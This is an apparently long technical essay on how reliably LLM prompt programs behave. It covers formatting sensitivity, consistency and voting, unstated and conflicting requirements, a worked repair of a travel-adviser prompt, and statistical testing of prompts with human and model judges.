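With early models, such changes could have large effects. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. In the film-review prompt, this would mean writing "REVIEW - " instead of "Review: ". They found that accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this and other early measurements. In one, the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B were 45 points apart. In another, which covered 20 models and 39 tasks, rewording the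 instructions could change which model performed best.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, such as "A" and "B", and ignore what it writes. Other tests search the output for the answer in a fixed form, and mark a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently. The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and compared these scoring methods with an LLM judge that decided whether each response meant the same as the correct answer.

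On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% under the old method, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The model had evidently been giving correct answers that the old method failed to recognise. On mathematics problems, where the conventional scoring software could recognise equivalent expressions, the templates made little difference under either method.

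This is more reassuring for people who compare models than for people who build software around them. A product that searches the model's output for the word "negative" will fail if a new prompt layout makes the model write "unfavourable" instead, even though an LLM judge would have accepted the answer.

A steady average can also hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions, and for 27% of them, the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The proportion was highest, at 48%, on graduate-level science questions, where a small model like Gemma 2 was probably often guessing. The researchers took the figures as evidence that templates have little effect, but changes on about a quarter of questions matter to a developer who needs the right answer for each customer.

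Later models handle rewording well on standard tests, but damaged text less well. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 0.4 points when the questions were paraphrased, but about 6.5 when individual words were altered. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated typing errors lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 in its "thinking" mode by an average of 14.7 percentage points, in tests of 100 questions. Accuracy fell most on arithmetic word problems and least on yes-or-no questions, perhaps because one misread word is enough to spoil a calculation.

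That result suggests that a longer chain of thought makes a model more fragile, but other evidence is mixed. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) concerns models that score how well a robot has carried out an instruction. Rewording the instruction sometimes changed the score for the same robot movements. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 more consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less so. Within a family of models, the larger ones tended to be more sensitive to wording. Developers therefore can't assume that a larger model or longer reasoning will reduce this sensitivity.

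### Changing details that should not matter

A prompt program also has to work when its inputs differ in unimportant ways, just as a person who can count the mugs in one photograph can count them in another.

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested this with a benchmark that asks what short Python functions return. GPT-5.2 answered 99.1% of the original problems correctly, but only 79.6% of the altered versions. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 99.1% on the originals, and slightly higher on the altered versions. GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, lost almost nothing. The weakness is therefore not common to all LLMs, and it could not have been detected from the original scores.

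*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

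The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variations in a family, they averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. All five succeeded at least once in every family, so they mostly failed at things they were able to do. Kelly and colleagues highlight results for 12 models, and the lowest consistent score among those was 18.6%.

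Independent errors alone would produce a drop of about this size. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, it will get all four questions in a family right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The scores are also a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. And 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which does not affect a prompt program that handles only text.

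### Right every time, or right at least once

Two measures of repeated success have confusingly similar names. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all k attempts succeed is

pass^k = pᵏ

and the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.9, the chance that all k = 8 attempts succeed (pass^k) is 0.43, and the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@k) is 0.99999999. The same model can therefore look unreliable or almost infallible, depending on the measure. The formula for pass^k, p^k, can also describe the steps of one long run, but here each attempt is a separate run.

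Attempts on the same input are usually not independent. Suppose a model is always right on 90% of inputs and always wrong on the rest. Its average accuracy is 0.9. For an input chosen at random, the chance that eight out of eight attempts succeed is also 0.9, and so is the chance that at least one does. A test that runs each input once cannot distinguish this model from one that fails at random on 10% of attempts. Users of the first model can learn which inputs to avoid, but users of the second can't, because any input might fail on any attempt.

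The right measure depends on how the output is used. If software can check the answer, for example by running tests on a generated program, one success in eight attempts may be enough. But an agent that issues refunds without anyone checking has to succeed every time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured the consistency of agents based on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted 165 tasks that involved searching the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks for an airline, five times each. If p̂ is the proportion of successful runs on a task, the task's consistency score is (2p̂ − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

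Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. The researchers combined it with other measures into an overall reliability score, which improved only slightly over two years while accuracy rose much faster. The score improved moderately on the airline tasks and almost not at all on the more open-ended ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from one run to the next, but in a different order.

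Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that the formula gives a perfect consistency score to a weak model that fails a task all five times. The researchers set the temperature to 0 to exclude sampling as a cause of variation, but reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, so the results for those models include the effects of sampling.

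In the same study, agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail, but some were much less accurate when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The newest models showed modest improvements. A failed tool usually returns an error message, but an agent gets no such signal when it misunderstands an instruction.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so an average may mislead. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting each measure separately and setting a minimum for each before testing.

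### Voting and retrying

A developer who can't make each run more reliable can run the prompt several times and take the most common answer. If each run labels a review correctly with probability 0.9, independently, the majority of three runs is right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

and the majority of five with probability 0.991. The chance of getting eight reviews in a row right rises from 0.43 to 0.80 with three votes per review, and to 0.93 with five. The cost rises three or five times as well.

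These figures assume that errors are spread evenly over the reviews. If the model is instead always right on 80% of reviews and guesses at random between the two labels on the other 20%, its average accuracy is again 90%, but voting cannot improve it, because the majority of any odd number of random guesses is right only half the time. Voting makes the model's most frequent answer more likely to be the final one, so it does harm when that answer is wrong. On reviews that the model labels correctly only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right just 35% of the time.

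Voting also requires answers that software can compare. The 1,000 texts about Feynman would have produced no majority, since the most common version appeared only 78 times. The runs must also differ. If the developer has made the output fully repeatable, five runs with the same seed will give the same answer. Changing the seed restores the variation due to sampling. Rewording the prompt for each run might also reduce the effect of an unlucky phrase, which would otherwise influence every vote.

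Retrying is cheaper if something can check the answers. With p = 0.9 and a perfect check, up to three attempts give a 99.9% chance of success and need only 1.11 runs on average. An imperfect check sets a limit. If it accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in five, then even with unlimited attempts, the proportion of accepted answers that are right is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.978

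For some tasks, such as judging whether a reviewer liked a film, an exact check would have to solve the original problem. The developer could instead ask the model how confident it is and retry when confidence is low. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, and found that recent models' average confidence matched their success rate more closely than older models' did. But using these ratings to decide when to retry depends on failures getting lower ratings than successes. Newer models were generally better at this on the airline tasks, but not on the open-ended ones, where some of the newest were worse than older models.

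Both remedies are safe only if an extra run does no harm. Five classifiers can label the same review without consequences, but an agent that has already refunded a customer may do so again on its second attempt. The developer has to delay such actions until the vote or check is over, or write the surrounding code so that it carries out a repeated request only once.

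## Can English say exactly what a program should do?

Making a model's output repeatable doesn't help if the prompt leaves out something important. An AI travel adviser whose prompt never mentions visas may repeatedly plan trips to China without telling travelers to check whether they need one. Edsger Dijkstra's essay *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979) is the classic argument against using English to instruct a machine.

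### What formal notation rules out

Dijkstra was answering proposals to build machines that people could instruct in their native languages. Supporters hoped that people would have less to do if the machine did more. He replied that communicating across an interface adds work of its own, and that a badly chosen interface can make more work for both the person and the machine.

Dijkstra's main argument was that formal notation makes nonsense easier to catch. A step in a formal notation is legitimate if it satisfies a few simple rules, and applying those rules exposes many statements that make no sense. In ordinary language, people write such statements all the time without noticing. He thought native languages feel natural largely because they make it easy to say things "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

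For example, a prompt might tell a model to list hotels that all cost less than the average for the list. This sounds like a reasonable way to ask for bargains. If the prices are p₁ to pₙ and their average is m, the instruction says

p₁ < m, p₂ < m, …, pₙ < m

Adding these up gives p₁ + … + pₙ < nm. But nm is the sum of the prices, so the sum would have to be smaller than itself, and no list can satisfy the instruction. Anyone who knows school algebra can work this out without thinking about hotels. Dijkstra likewise argued that formal symbols in general let schoolchildren do what once took a genius.

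High-level programming languages catch some nonsense automatically, turning many silly mistakes into error messages instead of wrong answers. Dijkstra considered this a significant improvement, but he did not think they caught everything, and they don't. For example, a program that searches for a list of hotels, each cheaper than the list's average price, is legal and will run, but it will find nothing.

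He also claimed that Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures. But Euclid wrote his proofs in words and diagrams, and mathematicians relied on them for about two thousand years. Ordinary language can be very precise if the writer defines terms and uses them strictly, but few people write prompts that way.

### Filling gaps from common sense

Dijkstra described the computer as a faithful slave that carries out its instructions even when they contain an obvious mistake. A current LLM, by contrast, may well point out that the hotel instruction is impossible, and it usually produces a sensible result even when a prompt leaves something out. A competent colleague also works from incomplete instructions, so perhaps a prompt does not need to be exact.

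Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, describe how people resolve ambiguous requests. Someone asked to buy a gallon of milk can ask which kind, or may remember what they bought last week or know that the other person likes organic milk. An LLM can ask only if someone is there to answer, and unless its context window contains such details, it has to rely on what people generally want.

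Model developers increasingly encourage people to leave details to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the desired outcome and letting the model choose how to reach it, because shorter prompts like this usually work better than long procedures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, OpenAI told developers to start over with the smallest prompt that works.

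### An experiment with unstated requirements

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models fill in essential requirements that a prompt leaves out. They call a prompt underspecified when such omissions leave several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible.

The researchers chose three tasks: giving travel advice, describing products and explaining code. For each, they compiled 20 requirements, such as mentioning visa rules or keeping an explanation under 500 words. Some came from prompts that developers already used. The rest came from GPT-4o, which generated candidates by brainstorming or by analysing smaller models' mistakes. The researchers kept a candidate if at least one of three people marked it as important. They wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20 requirements, in different combinations, so that every requirement appeared in half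 of the prompts.

A Python script or an LLM checked each response against all 20 requirements, including the unstated ones. A person reviewed 1,095 of the LLM's verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them.

The main test used GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024 or early 2025. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. On average, though, models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when it was left out, and 93.1 points less often in the worst case.

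Models were best at guessing requirements about format. In 70.7% of cases, they met such a requirement almost always. For conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather if it might disrupt the user's plans, the figure was only 22.9%. Even that overstates the models' ability, because the checks counted a requirement as met whenever it did not apply. If one request in five involves a visa, a model that never mentions visas will still score 80% on a requirement to mention them when relevant.

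These results measure more than common sense. One requirement was that travel advice include a section on safety for solo travellers. A sensible adviser, whether human or model, would leave this out when planning a family holiday. The researchers did not give the same incomplete instructions to people, so nobody knows how many of the 20 requirements a competent human travel agent would have guessed.

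Developers also often specify the wrong requirements. Models met 65.2% of the requirements in existing prompts without being told to. Only 14.3% of the requirements in those prompts were conditional, the kind that models most often miss.

Conditional requirements are also hard to discover by reading outputs. If a requirement is relevant to a fraction r of requests, the model violates it in a fraction v of those, and the developer notices a violation with probability d, then the number of outputs the developer must read to have a 95% chance of discovering it is

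n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − rvd)

With r = 0.2, v = 0.5 and d = 1, the result is 29 outputs. It rises to 598 if the requirement matters in one request in 20 (r = 0.05), the model violates it a fifth of the time (v = 0.2) and the developer notices half of the violations (d = 0.5). Liang and colleagues found in interviews that developers also revise their list of requirements as they learn what a model can do.

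### Gaps that a new model fills differently

A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop meeting it after an update. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. Most updates left behaviour unchanged or improved it. But after an update, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write product descriptions that readers could skim.

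Rewording or rearranging the rest of the prompt also affected how often a model met an unstated requirement. The rate varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, more than twice as much as for stated requirements. The researchers repeated the study with health advice and lesson plans and found the same pattern, although models guessed fewer of the unstated requirements (25.1%). The pattern also held for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model from 2025.

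The default behaviour of newer models still changes from version to version. OpenAI says in its guidance for GPT-6.2 that the model writes more concisely than earlier models, and advises developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise". A developer who never mentioned length will therefore get shorter answers after switching, and one who asked for concise answers may get answers that are too short.

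### Why not state everything?

Yang and colleagues found that models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt states many of them, which limits the obvious remedy of writing every requirement down. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one stated. When a prompt stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. The drop was much larger for some requirements. For example, GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples when explaining code.

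Stating a requirement therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit, and only the drawback if the model already meets the requirement by default. The researchers used two search programs to look for a better balance. One repeatedly rewrote the prompt, guided by the score on each requirement. The other kept the wording and searched for the best subset of requirements to state. In tests on Llama 3.3 with 19 requirements, the two programs raised accuracy by an average of 4.8 percentage points, and the prompts that stated only a subset were 41–45% shorter.

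The results behind that average varied widely by task. Both programs gained about eight or nine points on product descriptions, but neither gained a full point on travel advice. The method also needs an automatic check for every requirement, so it cannot help with requirements nobody has thought of.

### Following many instructions at once in 2026

Newer models can follow more instructions, but they still have limits. In July 2026, Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while obeying between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were the same every time, such as a range for the word count and an exact closing sentence. The others named words that the essay had to include or avoid. These are the proportions of essays that obeyed every rule:

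| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

Much of this decline comes from small errors compounding. If failures were independent and Sonnet 5 obeyed each rule 96.5% of the time, it would obey all 40 rules 24% of the time. But it also obeys each rule less reliably as more are added. At 96.5% per rule, about 6% of its essays, or nine of the 160 it wrote, would obey all 80 rules, and none did. With ten rules, by the same calculation, it obeyed each one 99.4% of the time. Laying the rules out as a list, a table or plain prose made no consistent difference.

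Models reach their limit much sooner when the rules are harder. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) combined up to 12 constraints from a set of 36 that included avoiding a letter throughout the text and making each sentence longer than the last. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, met all the constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six, and 12 of the models did so at three or fewer. Asking the models to plan first made no difference. Letting them correct their own work, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the limit by only one or two constraints.

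Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, and concluded that particular combinations of constraints do not cause the collapse. Failures do not seem to be independent for every model. DeepSeek V4 Pro met 22.4% of individual constraints and all of the constraints in 22.4% of its responses. If its failures were independent, the second figure would be far lower than the first, so this model must often have failed all the constraints in a response together.

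Real users often add requirements during a conversation. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations of four to ten user turns, with up to three constraints that a program could check. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met all of them on 48.4% of tasks. Early constraints were no more likely to fail than recent ones, so the models had not simply forgotten them. The score is low partly because the individual constraints are hard. Some require certain keywords to appear an exact number of times, and most models often failed even with only one constraint. Every task was possible, though, because the test included only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts.

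No single number can describe how many instructions a model can follow. Kutomanov (2026) explains in *Instruction Capacity* that in most tests, all the instructions apply to the same text, so adding one makes the others harder to satisfy. A 50-word limit is easy to meet until the prompt also requires five sources and a counterargument. To separate the number of instructions from this effect, he used rules that don't interact, each replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could apply 37 or 38 of these rules and still make 95% of the replacements correctly. That standard is more lenient than requiring every replacement to be correct, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty in the other tests comes from having to satisfy all the requirements at once.

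### Instructions that conflict

Some requirements contradict each other. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested every pair from a set of 22 instructions and found 15 pairs that are logically impossible to satisfy together. For example, an answer cannot be valid JSON, a data format for software, and also contain a bare line beginning "Summary:". When GPT-5-mini received eight instructions, including one to output JSON, its output followed that one and violated four of the others without warning. A compiler would have stopped with an error message at a bare "Summary:" line in a JSON file, but here the conflict was between two English sentences that were each fine on their own.

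Roughly a tenth of the remaining pairs were possible to satisfy together, but models still failed at them much more often than their performance on each instruction alone would predict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never wrote both exactly five bullet points and a section headed "Assumptions", although it could have put the assumptions in an ordinary paragraph.

The researchers also combined up to 20 instructions at random. With one instruction, all three models complied about 96% of the time. With 20, they followed between 20% (GPT-5-mini) and 60% (Sonnet 4.6) of the instructions. But a random set of 20 of the 22 instructions contains about 12 of the 15 impossible pairs on average. No model could have come close to 100%, and the low scores reflect contradictory prompts as much as weak models.

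Anand and Chattaraj then had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each set of instructions, grouping related ones and adding a note on which should take priority if two conflicted. The share of instructions followed rose by 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not rise for Sonnet 4.6. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that a stronger model already infers this structure from the original list. When two instructions can't both be followed, a priority note only determines which one the model will break, and the developer should probably make that decision.

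Milder conflicts are harder to see. In Yang and colleagues' study, stating one requirement lowered accuracy on the other by more than 5% in about 11.4% of pairs of requirements. Asking models for beginner-friendly explanations of code made them up to 41.1% less likely to cover things like error handling. A person can write an explanation that does both, but the easiest way to simplify one is to leave out the difficult parts.

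### Repairing a travel adviser's prompt

One of the prompts that Yang and colleagues collected sets up a travel adviser. Shortened and slightly reworded, it runs:

```
You are a trip adviser. Provide personalised itineraries and tips.
Ask users about their interests and dietary restrictions.
Clarify any ambiguous preferences.
Avoid booking or transaction handling.
Be friendly, casual and enthusiastic.
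```

A user asks for a seven-day trip to China in July.

The line about booking is ambiguous. It certainly stops the adviser from buying a train ticket, but it might also stop it from explaining how to buy one, which most travellers would want to know. The developer can settle this by writing:

```
Do not make bookings or take payments. You may explain how to book.
```

The prompt also lacks a condition for trips abroad. Simply adding "mention visas" would produce pointless remarks about visas for a weekend in the next town, and the right advice depends on the traveller's passport, which the user has not mentioned. A better version is:

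```
If the trip crosses a border, explain what the user needs in order to
enter the country. If you do not know which passport they hold, ask.
```

Finally, the instructions to provide an itinerary and to ask about preferences conflict. The user has said nothing about food or interests, so the adviser could reply with a plan based on guesses or with a list of questions and no plan. Programming languages settle such cases by rule. In a Python chain of "if" and "elif" conditions, for example, only the first branch whose condition is true will run. English has no such rule, so the developer has to state the order:

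```
If the destination or dates are missing, ask for them and wait.
Otherwise, write a draft plan first, say what you have assumed, and put
any questions at the end.
```

This also covers the question about the passport, which now comes after the plan.

The new version still doesn't cover travellers who change planes in a third country and need a transit visa. Entry rules may also have changed since the model was trained, and no wording can fix that, so the developer needs to connect the model to an up-to-date source. The prompt now contains more instructions too, and each one may make the model follow the others slightly less reliably.

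Ordinary code can take over some of them. A form could require the destination, dates and passport before the conversation starts. A few lines of code could then compare the passport with the destination and add the visa instruction only for trips abroad. The condition would be exact, and the model would have one fewer instruction to follow on every domestic trip.

### Specifications as the missing link

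Stoica and colleagues argue that the lack of clear specifications keeps LLM systems from becoming an engineering discipline. They distinguish a statement specification, which describes what a task should achieve, from a solution specification, which describes how to check the result. "Solve x³ − x = 0" provides both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. "What is the longest river in the world?" provides only a statement specification, because the question gives no way to check an answer such as "the Mississippi". A request for a poem in Shakespeare's style provides neither.

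They argue that five useful properties of engineered systems depend on specifications. Engineers can verify that a part works, find the fault if it doesn't, divide a system into parts, reuse those parts elsewhere, and let the system make decisions unsupervised. All of this requires knowing what each part should do. Early cars lacked some of these properties because workers fitted the parts by hand, and a door from one Ford Model K would not fit another without adjustment. An LLM component is similarly hard to replace if its prompt doesn't fully specify its behaviour, because nobody knows exactly what the rest of the system relies on.

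Some of their examples show the need for checks better than the need for clearer instructions. An Air Canada chatbot gave a customer the wrong refund policy, and the airline eventually had to honour it. It was already clear that the chatbot should state the policy correctly. The airline needed a way to compare the chatbot's answers with the actual policy before customers saw them.

Most conventional software, like LLM systems, lacks complete specifications. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that outside fields such as chip design and nuclear plant control, developers usually use informal documents and tests that miss many cases. Text editors and even databases still work well enough for people to rely on them, so incomplete specifications cannot be the whole difference between conventional software and LLM systems.

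Prompts and ordinary software differ more in who fills the gaps, and when. If a requirements document does not say whether a search should distinguish capital letters, the programmer has to choose, perhaps without noticing, and the code then does the same thing every time until someone changes it, even if nobody writes that behaviour down. Users can learn what it does, and other programs can depend on it. If a prompt leaves the same question open, the model settles it anew for each request, and may settle it differently after an update.

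Stoica and colleagues suggest having the model ask about anything unclear or state its assumptions. For example, if a user asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris, the model could specify that its answer is for a flight from Italy to France. A user driving from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, would then see the mistake. Another idea is to run a prompt several times and treat differing answers as a sign of ambiguity. This would probably miss the ambiguity in the Venice example, because a model is likely to choose Italy and France every time.

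Clarifying questions also work less well in a prompt program than in a conversation. A traveller can say which Paris they mean, but not whether the company wants its adviser to recommend competitors' hotels. Only the developer knows that, and the developer isn't there when the prompt runs. OpenAI notes that GPT-6.2 may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, which is helpful in a chat but would halt an unattended program. Developers therefore need to find the open questions while writing the prompt, for example by having the model list its assumptions on sample requests.

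### What prose, examples, tests and formal rules can fix

A developer is not limited to prose. Each way of stating a requirement settles some things and leaves others open:

| | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Purposes, exceptions and priorities, including things no program can measure | Borderline cases, and anything the writer did not think of |
| Examples | The right output for the inputs shown, including a tone that is hard to describe | Which features of the examples matter for other inputs |
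| Tests | Whether a particular output is acceptable | Inputs that nobody has tested, and qualities that are hard to score |
| Formal rules | A precisely defined property, for every possible input | Whether this is the property people wanted |

Stoica and colleagues give the example of a request for a program that counts how often the word "The" occurs in a file. The request leaves unclear whether "the" counts as well. The LLM assumed that it did, although the capital letter suggested otherwise. A developer could add a test that requires the answer 1 for the text "The cat saw the other cat". A program that ignores capitals will fail by returning 2, or 3 if it also counts the letters inside "other". But a program that counts "The" inside longer words such as "Then" will pass, because the test contains no such word. A formal rule can exclude that mistake too, by defining the answer as the number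 of words in the file exactly equal to "The", provided that it also defines what a word is.

No comparable rule exists for "friendly and enthusiastic". Two or three sample replies would probably convey the tone better than a definition, and an LLM judge could score new replies against them. Such scores depend on the judge, though. When Xu and colleagues replaced one judge with another, a model's score on instructions about things like tone changed by five to nine percentage points, although the ranking of the models stayed almost the same. Judges can also be too generous. Kutomanov cites an experiment in which a judge model accepted 65.7% of responses as following all ten instructions, while a program that checked the same instructions accepted 21.3%.

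A model may break a formal rule written into its prompt, so any guarantee has to come from ordinary software that enforces the rule, and it covers only what that software can check. Several companies' models can now produce output that always fits a format the developer defines, so the travel adviser's software could require a list of exactly seven days, each with a date and a price. Code could then add up the prices and reject any plan over budget, but it couldn't check whether the user would enjoy the trip.

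The ban on bookings needs the least language. The model cannot buy a ticket if the developer never connects it to a booking system, however someone words the request. The prompt then only has to stop the adviser from telling the user that it has bought one.

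## How is a prompt tested, and what happens when the model changes?

A test of ordinary code usually gives the same result every time, and a single failure shows that the code has a fault. A prompt program that fails a test may still be good enough to use, so its developer needs to know what proportion of all future requests it would handle acceptably. If the developer of the travel adviser tries 50 requests and 48 of the replies are acceptable, 96% is only an estimate of that proportion.

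### What 48 passes out of 50 can show

The simplest margin of error for an observed rate p̂ from n cases is 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 48 passes out of 50, this gives a range from 90.6% to 101.4%, which can't be right. The Wilson interval works better when the rate is close to 100%:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, the value for 95% confidence, the range is about 87% to 99%. The adviser might therefore fail anywhere from one user in a hundred to one in eight. This range is valid only if the 50 requests resemble the ones that users will make.

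Developers more often want to compare two versions. Suppose an edit lowers the true rate from 95% to 90%, which doubles the number of failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the developer needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430

cases for each version. With 50 cases per version, the chance of detecting the fall is only about 16%.

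That calculation assumes different cases for each version. Running both versions on the same cases usually requires fewer, because the developer can ignore every case that both pass or both fail. Suppose the new version breaks 6.5% of the cases and repairs 1.5%, so the pass rate again falls by five points. About 250 cases are then enough, and the developer would expect around 16 broken cases and four repaired ones. If the edit had made no difference, 20 changes would split at least that unevenly only about 1% of the time.

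Pairing reduces the number of cases needed only if both versions tend to fail on the same ones. If their failures were unrelated, the developer would need about 440 cases even with pairing. Some results will also vary from run to run, so it helps to run each case several times, but repeating the same 50 requests doesn't show how the prompt handles new ones. A paired test also produces a list of broken cases, which the developer can check for a common cause.

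### Writing the contract and collecting cases

Someone must decide what counts as a pass before any of this arithmetic is possible. In *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, Dingler (2026) recommends giving every prompt a contract that states its inputs, its outputs and how often it may fail. His example is a prompt that summarises customer-support tickets and rates their severity. The output must have the right format at least 99.5% of the time, and the severity rating must agree with a written guide for at least 97% of 114 reference tickets. A new version must also do no worse than the previous one.

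The thresholds in a contract have to suit the number of cases. With 114 tickets, a 97% agreement threshold allows three disagreements. A prompt whose true agreement rate is exactly 97% would pass about 55% of the time, and one with a true rate of 94% would pass about 8% of the time. If the developer runs each ticket once, the format requirement allows no failures, because one failure lowers the score to 99.1%.

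An evaluation set consists of test cases and a way of scoring them. Dingler's example draws new tickets from real use every month so the set keeps up with what customers write. A random sample may contain few examples of rare but important situations, such as a traveller who needs a transit visa. The developer can add more of these, but should then report their pass rate separately, because including them would distort the overall rate.

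The developer should also hold back some test cases while improving the prompt. Dingler compares adjusting a prompt until it works on a few visible inputs to overfitting, in which a trained network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. The prompt's score on cases the developer used to fix its wording will therefore be too high.

### Choosing checks and testing the judge

Code is the cheapest and most consistent way to check anything it can measure, such as whether an itinerary has seven days. People can judge whether its advice is sensible, but they are slow. A model acting as a judge is much faster and can handle varied wording, but it also makes mistakes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of deployed agents, found that 74% of respondents relied on human checks, 52% on model judges and 42% on rules, with many combining these methods.

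*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of research on model judges, describes an ordinary model judge as a function that takes an output and a fixed context and returns a verdict. Such a judge cannot look anything up, so it might approve confident visa advice that is two years out of date unless the developer supplies the current rules. Newer judges run as agents and can gather evidence themselves, but each verdict costs more.

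A developer should compare any judge with human grades before trusting it. Overall agreement is a poor measure for this, because a judge that approves everything will agree with people on 95% of replies if 95% of the replies are good. It is better to measure separately how often the judge accepts good replies and how often it accepts bad ones. If it accepts 98% of good replies and 30% of bad ones, a prompt with a true pass rate of 95% will appear to pass

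0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 94.6%

of the time. At a true rate of 90%, the apparent rate is 91.2%. The judge has shrunk a five-point fall to 3.4 points, and detecting it would take about 890 cases per version instead of 430.

Recent evidence on judges is mixed. The judge in Yang and colleagues' study of unstated requirements nearly always agreed with a person, but the one in the experiment Kutomanov cites, which ruled on ten instructions at once, passed about three times as many responses as a program did. It must have accepted at least 56% of the responses the program rejected. The difference may be partly because Yang and colleagues' judge considered one requirement at a time. Asking for ten separate verdicts and combining them in code is probably safer than asking for a single verdict on all ten.

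Xu and colleagues found that changing the judge can also change the score. A developer comparing two versions of a prompt therefore has to use the same judge prompt and model for both. The judge is a prompt program too, and an update to its model can make an unchanged product appear to get better or worse.

The criteria people use to grade outputs can also change. Shreya Shankar and colleagues studied this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), using a tool that suggested criteria for a prompt's outputs and then chose automatic checks that matched a person's grades. The nine practitioners who tried it could not work out all their criteria before they started, and revised them while grading because the outputs raised questions they had not considered. The researchers called this criteria drift.

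Someone grading the travel adviser might accept ten itineraries, notice that every day in the eleventh starts at six in the morning, and begin to reject such plans. The first ten grades then follow a different standard from the rest. The grader could avoid this, at least until users bring up something new, by grading a practice batch, writing down the resulting criteria and starting again. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), based on interviews with people who build LLM products, describes a similar process. The interviewees wanted automated evaluation but relied heavily on human judgement, and they often started from qualities they admitted were "fluffy".

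### Running the tests again

A regression is behaviour that was right before a change and wrong after it. Programmers guard against regressions in ordinary code by rerunning their tests after every edit. For a prompt program, the tests also have to run after a change to the examples, the model, its settings or the code that fills in the blanks in the prompt.

In ordinary code, a test that used to pass and now fails is nearly always a regression, but with a prompt it may have failed by chance. De Martino, Broccia and colleagues (2026) report in *From Prompting to Engineering* that a workshop discussion among six participants left open what should count as a regression when outputs vary. One possible definition is a fall in the overall pass rate, but the overall rate can hide serious damage to a small group of users. For example, it may rise even if the adviser gets worse on trips abroad, as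 long as it improves on domestic trips.

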